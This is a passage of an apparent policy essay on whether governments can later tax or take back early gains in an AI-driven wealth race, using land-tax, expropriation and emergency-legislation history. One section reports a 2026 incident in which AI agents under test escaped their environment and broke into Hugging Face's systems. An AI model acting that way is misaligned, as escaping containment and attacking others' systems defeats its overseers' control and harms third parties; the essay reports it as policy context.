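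The ITU cannot fine an operator, and the ISA has no power over a country that never joined it. This weak enforcement makes the rules easier to break, but it also makes a first claim less secure. A company mining the Moon would have to rely on its own government to defend its site, and rivals might not respect that government's view of the law. The leader would probably need enough power to hold what it took, whatever the treaties allowed.

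The problem is worse beyond the solar system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) observes that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so punishment would be nearly useless. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled star system might be fairly easy to defend. If so, the first settlers could keep it indefinitely, even if no court protected their title. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute, though even at that speed, the journey to most reachable galaxies would take up to 30 billion years.

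### Whether present claims would count

Some people expect that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons or galaxies. The essay *on owning galaxies* compares such shareholders to the Aztecs, who were rich in gold but could not stop the Spanish from taking it. On this view, a superintelligent AI with its own goals would have no reason to respect human ownership records. Even an AI that cared about people might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

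One commenter on the essay replies that AI systems might instead follow instructions written by companies and governments, whose leaders own a lot of property and would want to keep it. The old economy could then develop into the new one, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. This is another case of the pacing problem, but here slow institutions preserve existing ownership by failing to change it. Another commenter objects that technological transitions often let a new elite displace the old one, as industrialists displaced the landed aristocracy.

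These doubts are most convincing about paper claims to distant resources, so they weaken the case for hurrying to buy shares but not the case for hurrying to build. A share certificate could secure a galaxy only if every authority honoured it for billions of years, and nobody has good evidence about whether they would. The doubts matter less for a working mine or a solar farm in space, because its operator would have physical control even if property law disappeared. A legal collapse could even make such holdings more valuable, since possession would then matter more than title.

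## Whether late laws can undo early gains

The main objection to premise 5, the claim that nobody can later undo early holdings, is that a legislature that did not act during the race can still tax, regulate or take land, mines and power plants. Owners cannot move or hide these assets, and almost all land on Earth is in some state's territory, though a mine on an asteroid might be beyond any tax collector's reach. In 1975, after the oil price had roughly quadrupled in two years, Norway's parliament added a special tax of 25% on petroleum profits, which also applied to fields the state had licensed in the 1960s.

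### Taxing the rent

The American writer Henry George proposed the best-known late correction in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He thought landowners collect rent they did nothing to create. In the chapter *How Equal Rights to the Land May Be Asserted and Secured* (Standard Ebooks edition), he proposes letting owners keep their titles and taxing away the rent: "We may safely leave them the shell, if we take the kernel." The tax would rise with rents and replace all other taxes. George rejects the alternative of making all land public and leasing it to the highest bidders, which he considers a needless shock to people's habits.

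Suppose a company buys an acre of pasture for $1,000. The acre earns a rent of $50 a year, or 5% of its price, the same return investors can get elsewhere. A boom in solar power then raises the rent to $500 and the price to $10,000. If the state taxes 80% of the rent, the owner keeps $100 a year, and nobody will pay more than $2,000 for the acre. The tax removes $8,000 of the company's $9,000 gain. It doesn't reduce the supply of land, and if the state taxes what the acre could earn, the company can't avoid the tax by leaving the land idle.

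If this tax arrives five years after the boom, the company keeps $2,000 that the state would otherwise have collected, but the state's loss is limited to that amount because it collects $400 a year from then on.

Explosive growth affects that loss in two opposite ways. Suppose a site's rent is $1 million in the first year and doubles every year. The owner collects $31 million in the first five years, but the site earns $32 million in the sixth year alone, so a tax that starts then misses little compared with what it will collect later. But the owner can invest the early rents. If those investments also double every year, they will be worth $160 million by the sixth year, and a land tax reaches none of that money. A general wealth tax could, but money is much easier to move abroad than land.

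Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree with George that a tax on the rent of unimproved land doesn't distort anyone's decisions. They would treat rent from radio spectrum and unique datasets the same way. They distinguish rent from the normal return to capital, the minimum investors need to earn before they will invest. A tax on the site under a data centre leaves the site where it is, but a tax on the normal return to the building leads people to build less.

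Taxes on fixed resources can raise only limited revenue today. They would matter more if machines did most of the work, because in Korinek and Lockwood's model the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Rent is harder to identify outside land. A company that makes a fortune from an AI data centre may own something scarce, or it may be the lucky one of ten companies that took the same risk.

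Some taxes may work better if they come late. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research by Thümmel in which the best policy is to subsidise robots while automation is new, then tax them once they are cheaper and inequality has widened.

### Taking the land

Eminent domain is a state's power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. American courts normally set the compensation at the market value on the day of the taking. If the state takes the acre of pasture after the boom, it has to pay $10,000, and the company keeps its whole gain in cash.

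Hawaii used this power to redistribute land. In the 1960s, 72 private landowners held 47% of the state's land, and many families owned a house but only leased the ground under it. A 1967 law let the state buy these plots without the owners' consent and sell them to the tenants, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1984. The law broke up large estates, but their owners received the price of the land.

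A state could pay less for land by taxing it first. The 80% tax lowers the value of the acre in the example to $2,000, and the state could then buy it at that price. The owner ends up in almost the same position as if the state had taken the untaxed acre and paid a fifth of its value, but courts would usually allow the tax and forbid the underpayment. George opposed paying landowners at all. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had proposed common ownership of land with compensation, which George called "a careless concession".

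Japan and Taiwan paid their landlords far below market value after the Second World War. Under a 1946 law, Japan's government bought more than a third of the country's farmland and resold it to the tenants who worked it. The share of land under tenancy fell from 46% to about 10% by 1950. The government based its prices on 1945 values, and inflation had made the payments almost worthless by the time landlords received them. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that this compensation was adequate. That year, Taiwan's government bought rented land for two and a half times the value of the land's main annual crop, and paid with bonds and shares in state companies.

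These reforms took land that some families had held for generations. But the people who ordered them did not depend on landlords. An American army occupied Japan, and Taiwan's rulers had recently fled from mainland China and owned little land on the island. Elected governments in peacetime have rarely done anything as drastic.

### Taking back industrial fortunes

American competition law ended Standard Oil's control of oil refining about thirty years after the company gained it, but did not take any of the owners' wealth. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's company controlled around 90% of American refining. Congress passed its first competition law in 1890, the federal government sued under it in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in May 1911. Standard Oil split into 34 companies. By then, its share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds, partly because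 rivals had grown up around new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. Each shareholder received shares in all the new companies, and those shares soon rose in value, so Rockefeller became much richer after the break-up.

Between 1984 and 1996, Britain's Conservative governments sold the state's telephone, gas, water and electricity companies, often at prices that turned out to be very low. Labour won the election of May 1997 and two months later announced a windfall tax to recover some of what the state had lost. The Treasury valued each company at nine times its average annual profit in its first four years after privatisation, subtracted its sale price, and took 23% of the difference. A company sold for £1 billion that went on to earn £200 million a year would owe £184 million. The tax raised £5.2 billion, up to thirteen years after the sales.

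However, the companies' owners in 1997 paid this tax. An investor who bought cheap shares in 1989 and sold them at a profit in 1995 paid nothing, while whoever bought those shares at full price bore part of the cost.

Russia went much further with Yukos, the oil company that Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank had won in the loans-for-shares auctions. In October 2003 police arrested Khodorkovsky, who had been funding opposition parties. The tax authorities demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit for $9.35 billion. The winner was a little-known company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in 2007.

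So a determined state needed about four years to reverse one of the largest gains of the 1990s, but it relied very little on the law. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had used tax claims to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the main shareholders $50 billion. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and still had not paid. Other Russian owners learned that their property depended on the president's favour. The public gained some revenue, but control of the oil passed from one small group to another. Premise 5 concerns ordinary political means, and Yukos is weak evidence that those would have worked.

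### What protects the first owners

Investment treaties let a foreign company take a state to arbitration if the state seizes its property or treats it unfairly. In 2007 Ecuador raised its windfall tax on oil to 99% of revenue above a reference price. Arbitrators found that this broke a treaty with France, and the oil company Perenco eventually won roughly $400 million for the tax and for the state's later takeover of its fields. Domestic owners can sometimes get the same protection through a foreign holding company. The Yukos shareholders, for example, were companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man but ultimately controlled by Russians.

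These treaties can also bind a country after it withdraws. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, which the Yukos tribunal applied, must protect existing investments for another 20 years. That may be tolerable now, but an economy that doubled every year would grow about a million-fold in that time. The treaties don't forbid ordinary taxes, however, and a land tax that treats all owners alike would be much harder to challenge than Ecuador's tax was.

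The economist Gordon Tullock described another obstacle in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). One of his examples is the taxi medallion, a licence that a city issues in limited numbers. The first holders make a large gain, but later buyers pay a price that includes the expected profits, so they earn only a normal return. Abolishing the limit would cause later buyers heavy losses without taking anything from the people who made the gain. New York medallions sold for over $1 million in 2014. Within a few years, competition from Uber had cut the price to less than a fifth of that, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one could not repay their loans.

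The same would happen with the acre of pasture if the company sold it to a pension fund for $10,000 before the tax arrived. The company would keep its $9,000, and the fund would lose $8,000. The longer the law takes, the more owners will have bought at the pre-tax price, as the fund did. If first owners sell a tenth of their remaining sites each year, 27% of the sites will have new owners after three years and 65% after ten. A capital gains tax could apply to the first owner's profit, but only if it was already in force at the time of the sale. A later land tax would still be possible, but Tullock's trap would make it less fair, and its opponents would attract more sympathy.

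Owners can also use their wealth to prevent a correction. In 1909 the British government proposed a 20% tax on increases in land value that did not come from the owner's improvements. The House of Lords, which was full of landowners, rejected the entire budget. The government had to win an election to pass it, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block budgets. Parliament still repealed the land taxes in 1920, after they had raised less than they cost to collect.

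### If the state no longer needed its citizens

British voters in 1910 could pressure their rulers partly because the country needed their work, their taxes and, a few years later, their service in the army. Several authors argue that AI would weaken that pressure. This is the most serious reason to think a late correction might never come.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they cannot function without their people's work and cooperation. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry that they will refuse orders. If AI systems produced most of the revenue and did most of the policing, both of these pressures would weaken, even if elections continued.

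*The Intelligence Curse* compares robot soldiers to ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. Robot soldiers could move power back towards whoever owns the factories.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they feared revolution and could not run their factories during a strike. In what he presents as an unlikely worst case, machines would do the work and AI systems would help suppress dissent, so elites would have less to fear. Governments would also lose income tax revenue just as more people needed support, and would have to negotiate new taxes with AI companies. Carvalho expects the companies would gain a say over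 public spending in return. They would have less leverage if anyone could build a leading AI model cheaply, but elites would still stop depending on workers.

A late tax could even make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people come to depend on state payments funded by taxes on AI, the state gains economic power over them and loses a reason to listen to them. They think AI taxes would help for a while but not solve the problem permanently, partly because countries that restrained AI might fall behind those that did not.

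Most of the evidence for these fears comes from oil. Rentier states are countries whose governments get most of their income from a natural resource instead of from taxing their people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine predict that AI revenue would affect governments the way resource income affects rentier states. *Position* (2026), which supports taxing AI by the amount of text and other data it processes, argues similarly and concludes that such taxes must pass before governments lose their incentive to enact them. It also states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, where deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to figures that Drago and Laine quote. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person, but its rate fell only from 263 to 109.

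Political scientists who study oil have found a narrower effect than Drago and Laine's argument requires. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with a higher oil income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy. But among countries that were already democratic, some studies find that oil makes democracy more stable, others find no such effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democratic. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception because it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, but they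 think few countries could match it.

On this evidence, AI revenue would be more likely to entrench the government of China than to end democracy in the United States. But the comparison with oil is seriously limited, because oil can replace a government's tax revenue but not its soldiers, police and officials. Every state observed so far, including the richest oil states, has needed some people to obey orders.

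Another reply comes from *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, which argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments spend enormous sums on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections might stop constraining a government once it could safely ignore the results. A long habit of holding elections could delay that, but it is hard to say for how long.

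These arguments also conflate a state's independence from its citizens with its independence from private owners. A state that no longer needed its citizens might neglect them, but that would not make it friendlier to private owners. With its own robot police, it could seize a company's power plants more easily than Russia seized Yukos. Early owners would be safe only if the state depended on them, for example because they supplied the AI systems that ran its army and tax office. Carvalho's worry about bargaining is therefore closer to premise 5 than the comparison with oil states is. If the state did not depend on early owners, ordinary people would still be shut out, but the winners of the original race might be shut out too.

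### Countries with no AI company to tax

Most countries could not take back the gains of AI companies even if their voters demanded it. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht points out that the US government could tax its leading AI companies or even expropriate them, while 193 other countries have no such company to tax or expropriate. He thinks Americans who fear being left behind for good are among the people best protected from it.

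An AI company can avoid much of a foreign government's tax on its local profits by shifting them to a tax haven. Suppose the company earns $100 million in a country, and its local subsidiary pays $95 million of that to an affiliate in a tax haven for the right to use the AI model. The country can then tax only the remaining $5 million, which yields $1.25 million at a rate of 25%. Carvalho expects this kind of avoidance to put great strain on public finances outside the United States, and thinks it will be hard to stop as the companies gain influence.

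Taxes on sales are harder to avoid. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI services when households buy them, which governments could do through existing value-added taxes. A 20% tax on the same $100 million of sales would raise $20 million. But local customers would probably pay most of it through higher prices, so it would recover little of the company's gain. Carvalho also warns that such taxes raise little money if most people are out of work. Governments may also be unable to keep a tax that a stronger country opposes. Canada passed a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies but dropped it in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

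Physical sites give these countries some leverage. Leicht proposes that they offer land, electricity and permission to build data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the best AI models. A few have more leverage because they make something the AI industry cannot do without, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips or South Korean memory. A country can also tax the rent from any data-centre site inside its borders, whoever owns it. But it would have less to bargain with if it had already sold its best sites to foreign companies, and an investment treaty might stop it from taking them back cheaply.

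### When delay becomes lock-in

Delay does harm but still leaves room for a remedy as long as a government can reach the asset and is willing to act against its owner. A powered site in Texas stays within reach for as long as it exists. If Texas started taxing the site's rent ten years late, the lost revenue and the unfairness to later buyers could be very large, but neither would stop the next legislature from correcting the distribution of income.

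Some gains move beyond a government's reach within that time, such as rent that an owner has invested abroad or ore that a mining company has sold. To recover that money, the government would need taxes on capital as well as on land, and cooperation from the countries where the money went.

Early gains become locked in only if the government also loses the ability or the will to act at all. This could happen if the first owners came to control lawmaking, or if the state could no longer function without their AI systems. It could also happen if the government no longer needed its citizens and had no reason of its own to redistribute. A late law would therefore have to pass before that political change, which could come long after somebody had bought the last good site, or before the race began, as in Russia.

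Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022 the average rich country got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes, while Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. The paper treats a rise towards those oil shares, with the money coming from AI companies, as a sign that governments are ceasing to depend on people. Norway's democracy is healthy at 30%, so a high share is a poor warning by itself. It would be more worrying if governments also began to drop popular taxes whenever the largest AI companies objected.

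## How quickly governments can act, with and without AI

If a correction has to pass before the first owners control the government, a legislature's top speed matters as well as its usual one. The EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act and bring it into force, but legislatures have made bigger changes within weeks in emergencies.

### Laws passed in weeks

| Law | Trigger | Enacted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
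| Emergency Banking Act, US | Michigan closes its banks, 14 February 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 23 |
| Bank rescue, US | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| Pandemic relief (CARES Act), US | World Health Organization declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 16 |
| Emergency energy levies, EU | Gas price peaks, 26 August 2022 | 6 October 2022 | 41 |

An economy that doubled every year would grow by about 8% in 41 days, slightly less than today's economy grows during a three-year lag. So all four laws would have kept pace with such an economy, at least up to enactment. But the dates make the governments look faster than they were, because the count starts when the problem had become impossible to ignore. American banks had been failing since 1930, and Russia had invaded Ukraine 224 days before the EU adopted its levies.

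President Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933 and closed every bank in the country two days later. Officials who had stayed on from the previous administration had already drafted much of the law he needed. The House of Representatives debated it for 40 minutes with only one copy of the bill in the chamber, and Roosevelt signed it that night. Few members can have known what they were voting for. One section let the president control gold and foreign exchange in any emergency he declared, even in peacetime, and Congress did not take that power back until 1977.

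Roosevelt used the power within a month to make Americans hand in nearly all their gold coins and bullion at $20.67 an ounce. In January 1934 the government raised the price to $35, which gave the Treasury a 69% gain. Gold is a durable resource, and the government used an emergency law to take it from its holders before they could profit from the price rise.

In 2008, Treasury officials sketched a plan for rescuing banks five months before Lehman Brothers failed. After the failure, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page draft that asked for $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing how he spent it. The House rejected an expanded version, and share prices plunged. Four days later, the House passed another version, which included more oversight. Its wording was still broad enough for Paulson to buy shares in banks instead of the bad mortgage assets he had planned to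 buy. A congressional panel overseeing the rescue estimated that the Treasury paid $254 billion for assets worth $176 billion.

The pandemic law set off a race for money by offering loans to small firms first come, first served. Firms did not have to repay the loans if they spent most of the money on wages. The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022) that only 23 to 34% of the programme's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that most of the rest went to the firms' owners and creditors. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that potentially fraudulent applicants had received over $200 billion from this and a related programme, though the agency put the figure much lower.

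The EU's 2022 energy levies come closest to a fast tax on rent. Expensive gas had raised the price of all electricity, so wind farms and nuclear plants earned far more although their costs had hardly changed. The EU capped the revenue they could keep at €180 per megawatt-hour. It also imposed a tax of at least 33% on oil, gas and coal companies' profits above 120% of their recent average. A company that usually earned €100 million and made €300 million in 2022 would owe about €59 million at the minimum rate. Governments agreed on the tax in October, but they could apply it to profits from the whole year and so recover some of the revenue they would have lost by acting late.

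The levies passed quickly because an emergency clause in the EU treaties lets national governments act by majority vote without the European Parliament's approval. This route weakened scrutiny and created a legal risk. ExxonMobil sued within three months, arguing that the EU had exceeded its powers.

In all four cases the damage was visible and was costing people money every day. The governments also had a plan or a legal shortcut ready, and their leaders wanted to act. Quiet purchases of pasture would not put the same pressure on governments, but a sudden rise in the price of land or electricity might, as it did in 2022.

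### The response to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a senator introduced a bill on testing AI models that same day. Two days later, two House members introduced another, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

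Congress already had a 269-page draft bill, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would make the largest AI developers hire independent auditors every six months and fine them up to $1 million a day for each violation. Its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

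By 1 December, 138 days after the disclosure, Congress had not passed it. Part of the delay was procedural. The original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into eleven bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Those assigned to the science committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House was also about to leave until after the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

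Disagreement probably mattered more than procedure. Some legislators wanted audits, while others planned a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, even though several came from the heads of AI companies. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. Incoming committee chairs also promised investigations, including into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects more bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other the White House.

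The White House's main response was an agreement with no legal force. On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a review by their boards. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials he announced five days after the signing, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

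The federal government issued binding orders quickly when it could use existing powers. In June, before the attack, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls and that a legal technology firm sued. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. It did not have to ask for comments first because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedure. Neither measure addressed the failure behind the Hugging Face attack.

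Some states had acted before the attack. California has required large AI developers to report certain serious safety incidents since January 2026, and Saxena lists New York and Illinois as the other states with laws on the most advanced models. The June draft would have replaced such laws with federal rules for at least three years, so a late federal law can also undo an earlier state one.

The attack was visible and Congress had legislative text, but it was under less pressure to act than in the emergencies of 1933 and 2008. Ordinary people could still use their bank accounts the next morning, and no deadline forced the two parties to compromise. The episode is therefore good evidence that governments may be slow to act on an AI danger even after it has appeared, but weaker evidence of how fast they could act if they agreed.

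### What governments have done with AI so far

An obvious objection is that AI would speed up governments too. Officials already use it in several stages of rulemaking, but most of the impressive figures are forecasts.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In 2025 it announced that AI would help write its laws, and officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster and halve its cost. The Express Tribune (2026) attributes both figures to internal projections. In November 2026 the minister in charge, Maryam Al Hammadi, still described 70% as a target for a system under development, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Her government hopes to give officials and legislators access to the system in 2027.

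The system is meant to link every law to court rulings, government services and public opinion. It would look for gaps, propose drafts for specialists to review, and measure each law's effects after it takes effect. A government white paper calls the underlying database a digital twin of the country's law. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* notes that the white paper prioritises clear, coherent legislation over "faster law", and that an authorised human is to stay in command at each critical point.

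A 70% cut might not be enough. It would reduce the AI Act's 39 months to just under 12, and an economy that doubled every year would still almost double in that time. Such a cut may also be easier to achieve in the Emirates than elsewhere, because the country's rulers approve federal laws and its partly elected council mainly gives advice. Negotiations between 27 governments and an elected parliament took up much of the AI Act's 39 months. Even in the Emirates, rules can lag behind the technology. Al Hammadi said self-driving vehicles were already operating commercially while the Cabinet was still preparing a decision to regulate them.

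Presight helped write the white paper, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Presight is part of G42, an Emirati AI group that also builds data centres. If a supplier like this ran the system that identified gaps in the law, that supplier could have an interest in which gaps the government noticed.

In the United States, the Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which republishes a ProPublica investigation, describes a meeting at which the department's chief lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce the first version. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already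 used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published it.

Some of the department's rule writers were skeptical, telling ProPublica that the work requires knowledge of the subject and of existing law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Former federal officials also warned that courts might overturn regulations written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

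Faster drafting also makes rules easier to repeal. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. If officials used AI mainly to repeal rules, the government would act faster, but the winners of a wealth race would face fewer rules.

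Britain has better evidence, but for a narrower task. Its government built a tool called Consult that sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes. In its first trial, in 2025, it analysed more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures for the Scottish government, and officials found that its results were nearly identical to their own. It later sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that such tools could save officials 75,000 days of work a year. This is again a forecast, and the labour saved can be much larger than the reduction in the time it takes to make a law.

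### The stages that AI can shorten

To issue a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and then justify its final rule in detail. Judges may strike the rule down if they find errors of fact or logic in that justification (Ascher 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The example below follows an invented rule that takes two years to go through these steps. The AI column assumes that research, drafting and reading become ten times faster and everything else stays the same.

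| Stage | Months now | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and draft the proposal | 10 | 1 |
| White House review | 3 | 3 |
| Public comments | 2 | 2 |
| Read the comments and write the final rule | 5 | 0.5 |
| Second White House review | 3 | 3 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **10.5** |

A tenfold speed-up in most of the work makes the whole process only 2.3 times faster. If output doubled every year, the economy would grow 1.8-fold before the rule took effect, compared with fourfold without the speed-up. Instant drafting would save only another month and a half. If the White House also finished each review in a week, the total would fall to about five months. Keeping the gap at its present size would require finishing the process in six and a half weeks, but the comment period and the final wait alone take three months.

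Comment periods could be shorter if everyone had a capable AI adviser. A farmer's adviser could find a proposal on the day it appeared, explain what it meant for the farm and draft an objection. The farmer would still have to decide what to object to, and might want to talk to neighbours first. If the government allowed only a day, most people would leave the decision to their advisers, and officials would learn what the advisers predicted people wanted.

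The vote takes minutes, as it did in 1933, but reaching an agreement that a majority will vote for usually takes months. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help with this. In their example, AI delegates for two rivals exchange secrets that neither side would normally reveal, produce only the agreed deal and forget everything else. That could speed up a treaty that benefits both sides. It would help less with a land tax, because landowners know they will lose unless somebody compensates them.

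Courts can also move quickly. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge to a law that could ban it and ruled seven days later, two days before the law was due to take effect. But both sides agreed on most of the facts. An owner who disputes the value of a seized site needs time to collect evidence and question the government's experts. The judge also needs enough time to consider ruling against the government, or the appeal is of little use.

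Rushing carelessly can make the whole process longer. Suppose an agency issues the hypothetical rule in 10.5 months, and a court strikes it down 18 months later because the justification is full of errors. If the agency takes another 10.5 months to replace it, a sound rule arrives after 39 months, compared with 24 for the careful version. The defective rule may apply until the court strikes it down, unless the court suspends it first.

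### Human judgement and delegation

Notice periods are only one example of the bottleneck that MacAskill and Moorhouse see in human brains and fixed schedules. New institutions and treaties can also take years to negotiate. Officials usually serve terms of several years, so many of those in charge when the change began would still be in charge when it ended. They may also be slow to use help from AI. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants who work on sensitive subjects cannot easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Politicians already choose their human advisers partly for loyalty, and might similarly ignore unwelcome advice from an AI.

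Officials could act faster by delegating more decisions to AI. Al Hammadi gives the example of an AI agent that processes an application for a trade licence and issues it. She added that applicants must be able to find out which authority is responsible and challenge a decision that is wrong or biased. AI can issue such a licence quickly because legislators have already settled who qualifies. They have usually not settled how much land one company may own, or who should share the rent from an orbit. AI could apply rules on these questions within seconds, but if it also chose the rules, citizens would have given up the decision they were worried about losing.

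Delegation can also spread mistakes as quickly as correct decisions. From 2015, an Australian scheme called Robodebt compared welfare payments with people's average income and automatically demanded money back. The averages poorly reflected the earnings of people with irregular work. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and the government took about four years to concede in court that the method was unlawful. The software was simple, and a modern AI system would probably have detected the flaw in the averages. But officials had been warned early on that the scheme might be unlawful and went ahead, so better software would not necessarily have stopped them.

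Still, the limit on human judgement is less strict than it sounds. Roosevelt and Paulson chose a direction and left the rest to other people, without understanding every detail of what they signed or spent. A future president could leave the details to AI systems and correct mistakes later. Such delegation works best for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a temporary levy, and worst for permanent grants of property.

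### Companies would have the same tools

A regulated company could use AI to slow the government down, for example by generating fake public comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing the repeal.

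Most of those comments repeated a few standard texts, which officials could group together and answer once. A language model could write thousands of comments that each raised a different technical objection. American agencies have to answer significant objections, and a court may overturn a rule if they miss one. Officials could use AI to read and answer the comments, but they would spend some of the time saved on work that the companies' AI had created. Companies could also use AI to create more work for officials in court, where East Texas oil companies blocked quota after quota without it.

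AI would also speed up companies' decisions more than governments', because one executive can approve a purchase without first inviting public comment. Suppose a developer currently needs six months to find, assess and buy a site, and an agency needs two years to make a rule. The developer can complete four purchases, one after another, before the rule is finished. If AI cuts the developer's time to two weeks and the agency's to 10.5 months, the developer can complete more than twenty. In practice, sellers, power companies, builders and any required permits would slow the developer down.

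## What keeping pace would require

Companies can use the same AI tools as officials, so drafting laws faster would probably not be enough for governments to catch up. But governments can also change what happens while a law is pending. They could settle who owns a resource before a rush begins, grant only temporary rights, write rules that adjust automatically, or let officials pause a rush until legislators decide. They could also try to slow the AI transition.

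### Settling ownership before the rush

Norway claimed its seabed before anyone had found oil there. In 1958 its geological survey dismissed the possibility of oil off the coast, but the discovery of a large Dutch gas field the next year changed people's minds. According to Norwegian Petroleum's official account, *Norway's petroleum history*, the American company Phillips Petroleum offered $160,000 a month in October 1962 to explore Norway's continental shelf, the relatively shallow seabed off its coast. The authorities saw this as an attempt to get exclusive rights and refused to hand the whole shelf to one company.

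Norway's government declared sovereignty over its continental shelf on 31 May 1963. It presented a bill the same day, and parliament passed it two weeks later, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The Act made the state the owner of whatever lay under the seabed, so a company needed a licence and could not acquire a field just by finding it first. The state awarded its first licences in 1965, and Phillips found the giant Ekofisk field at the end of 1969.

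Early state ownership addresses premise 3, the claim that whoever secures the resource first gets the gain. It also makes regulatory lag less harmful, because nobody can take the resource while officials work out the details.

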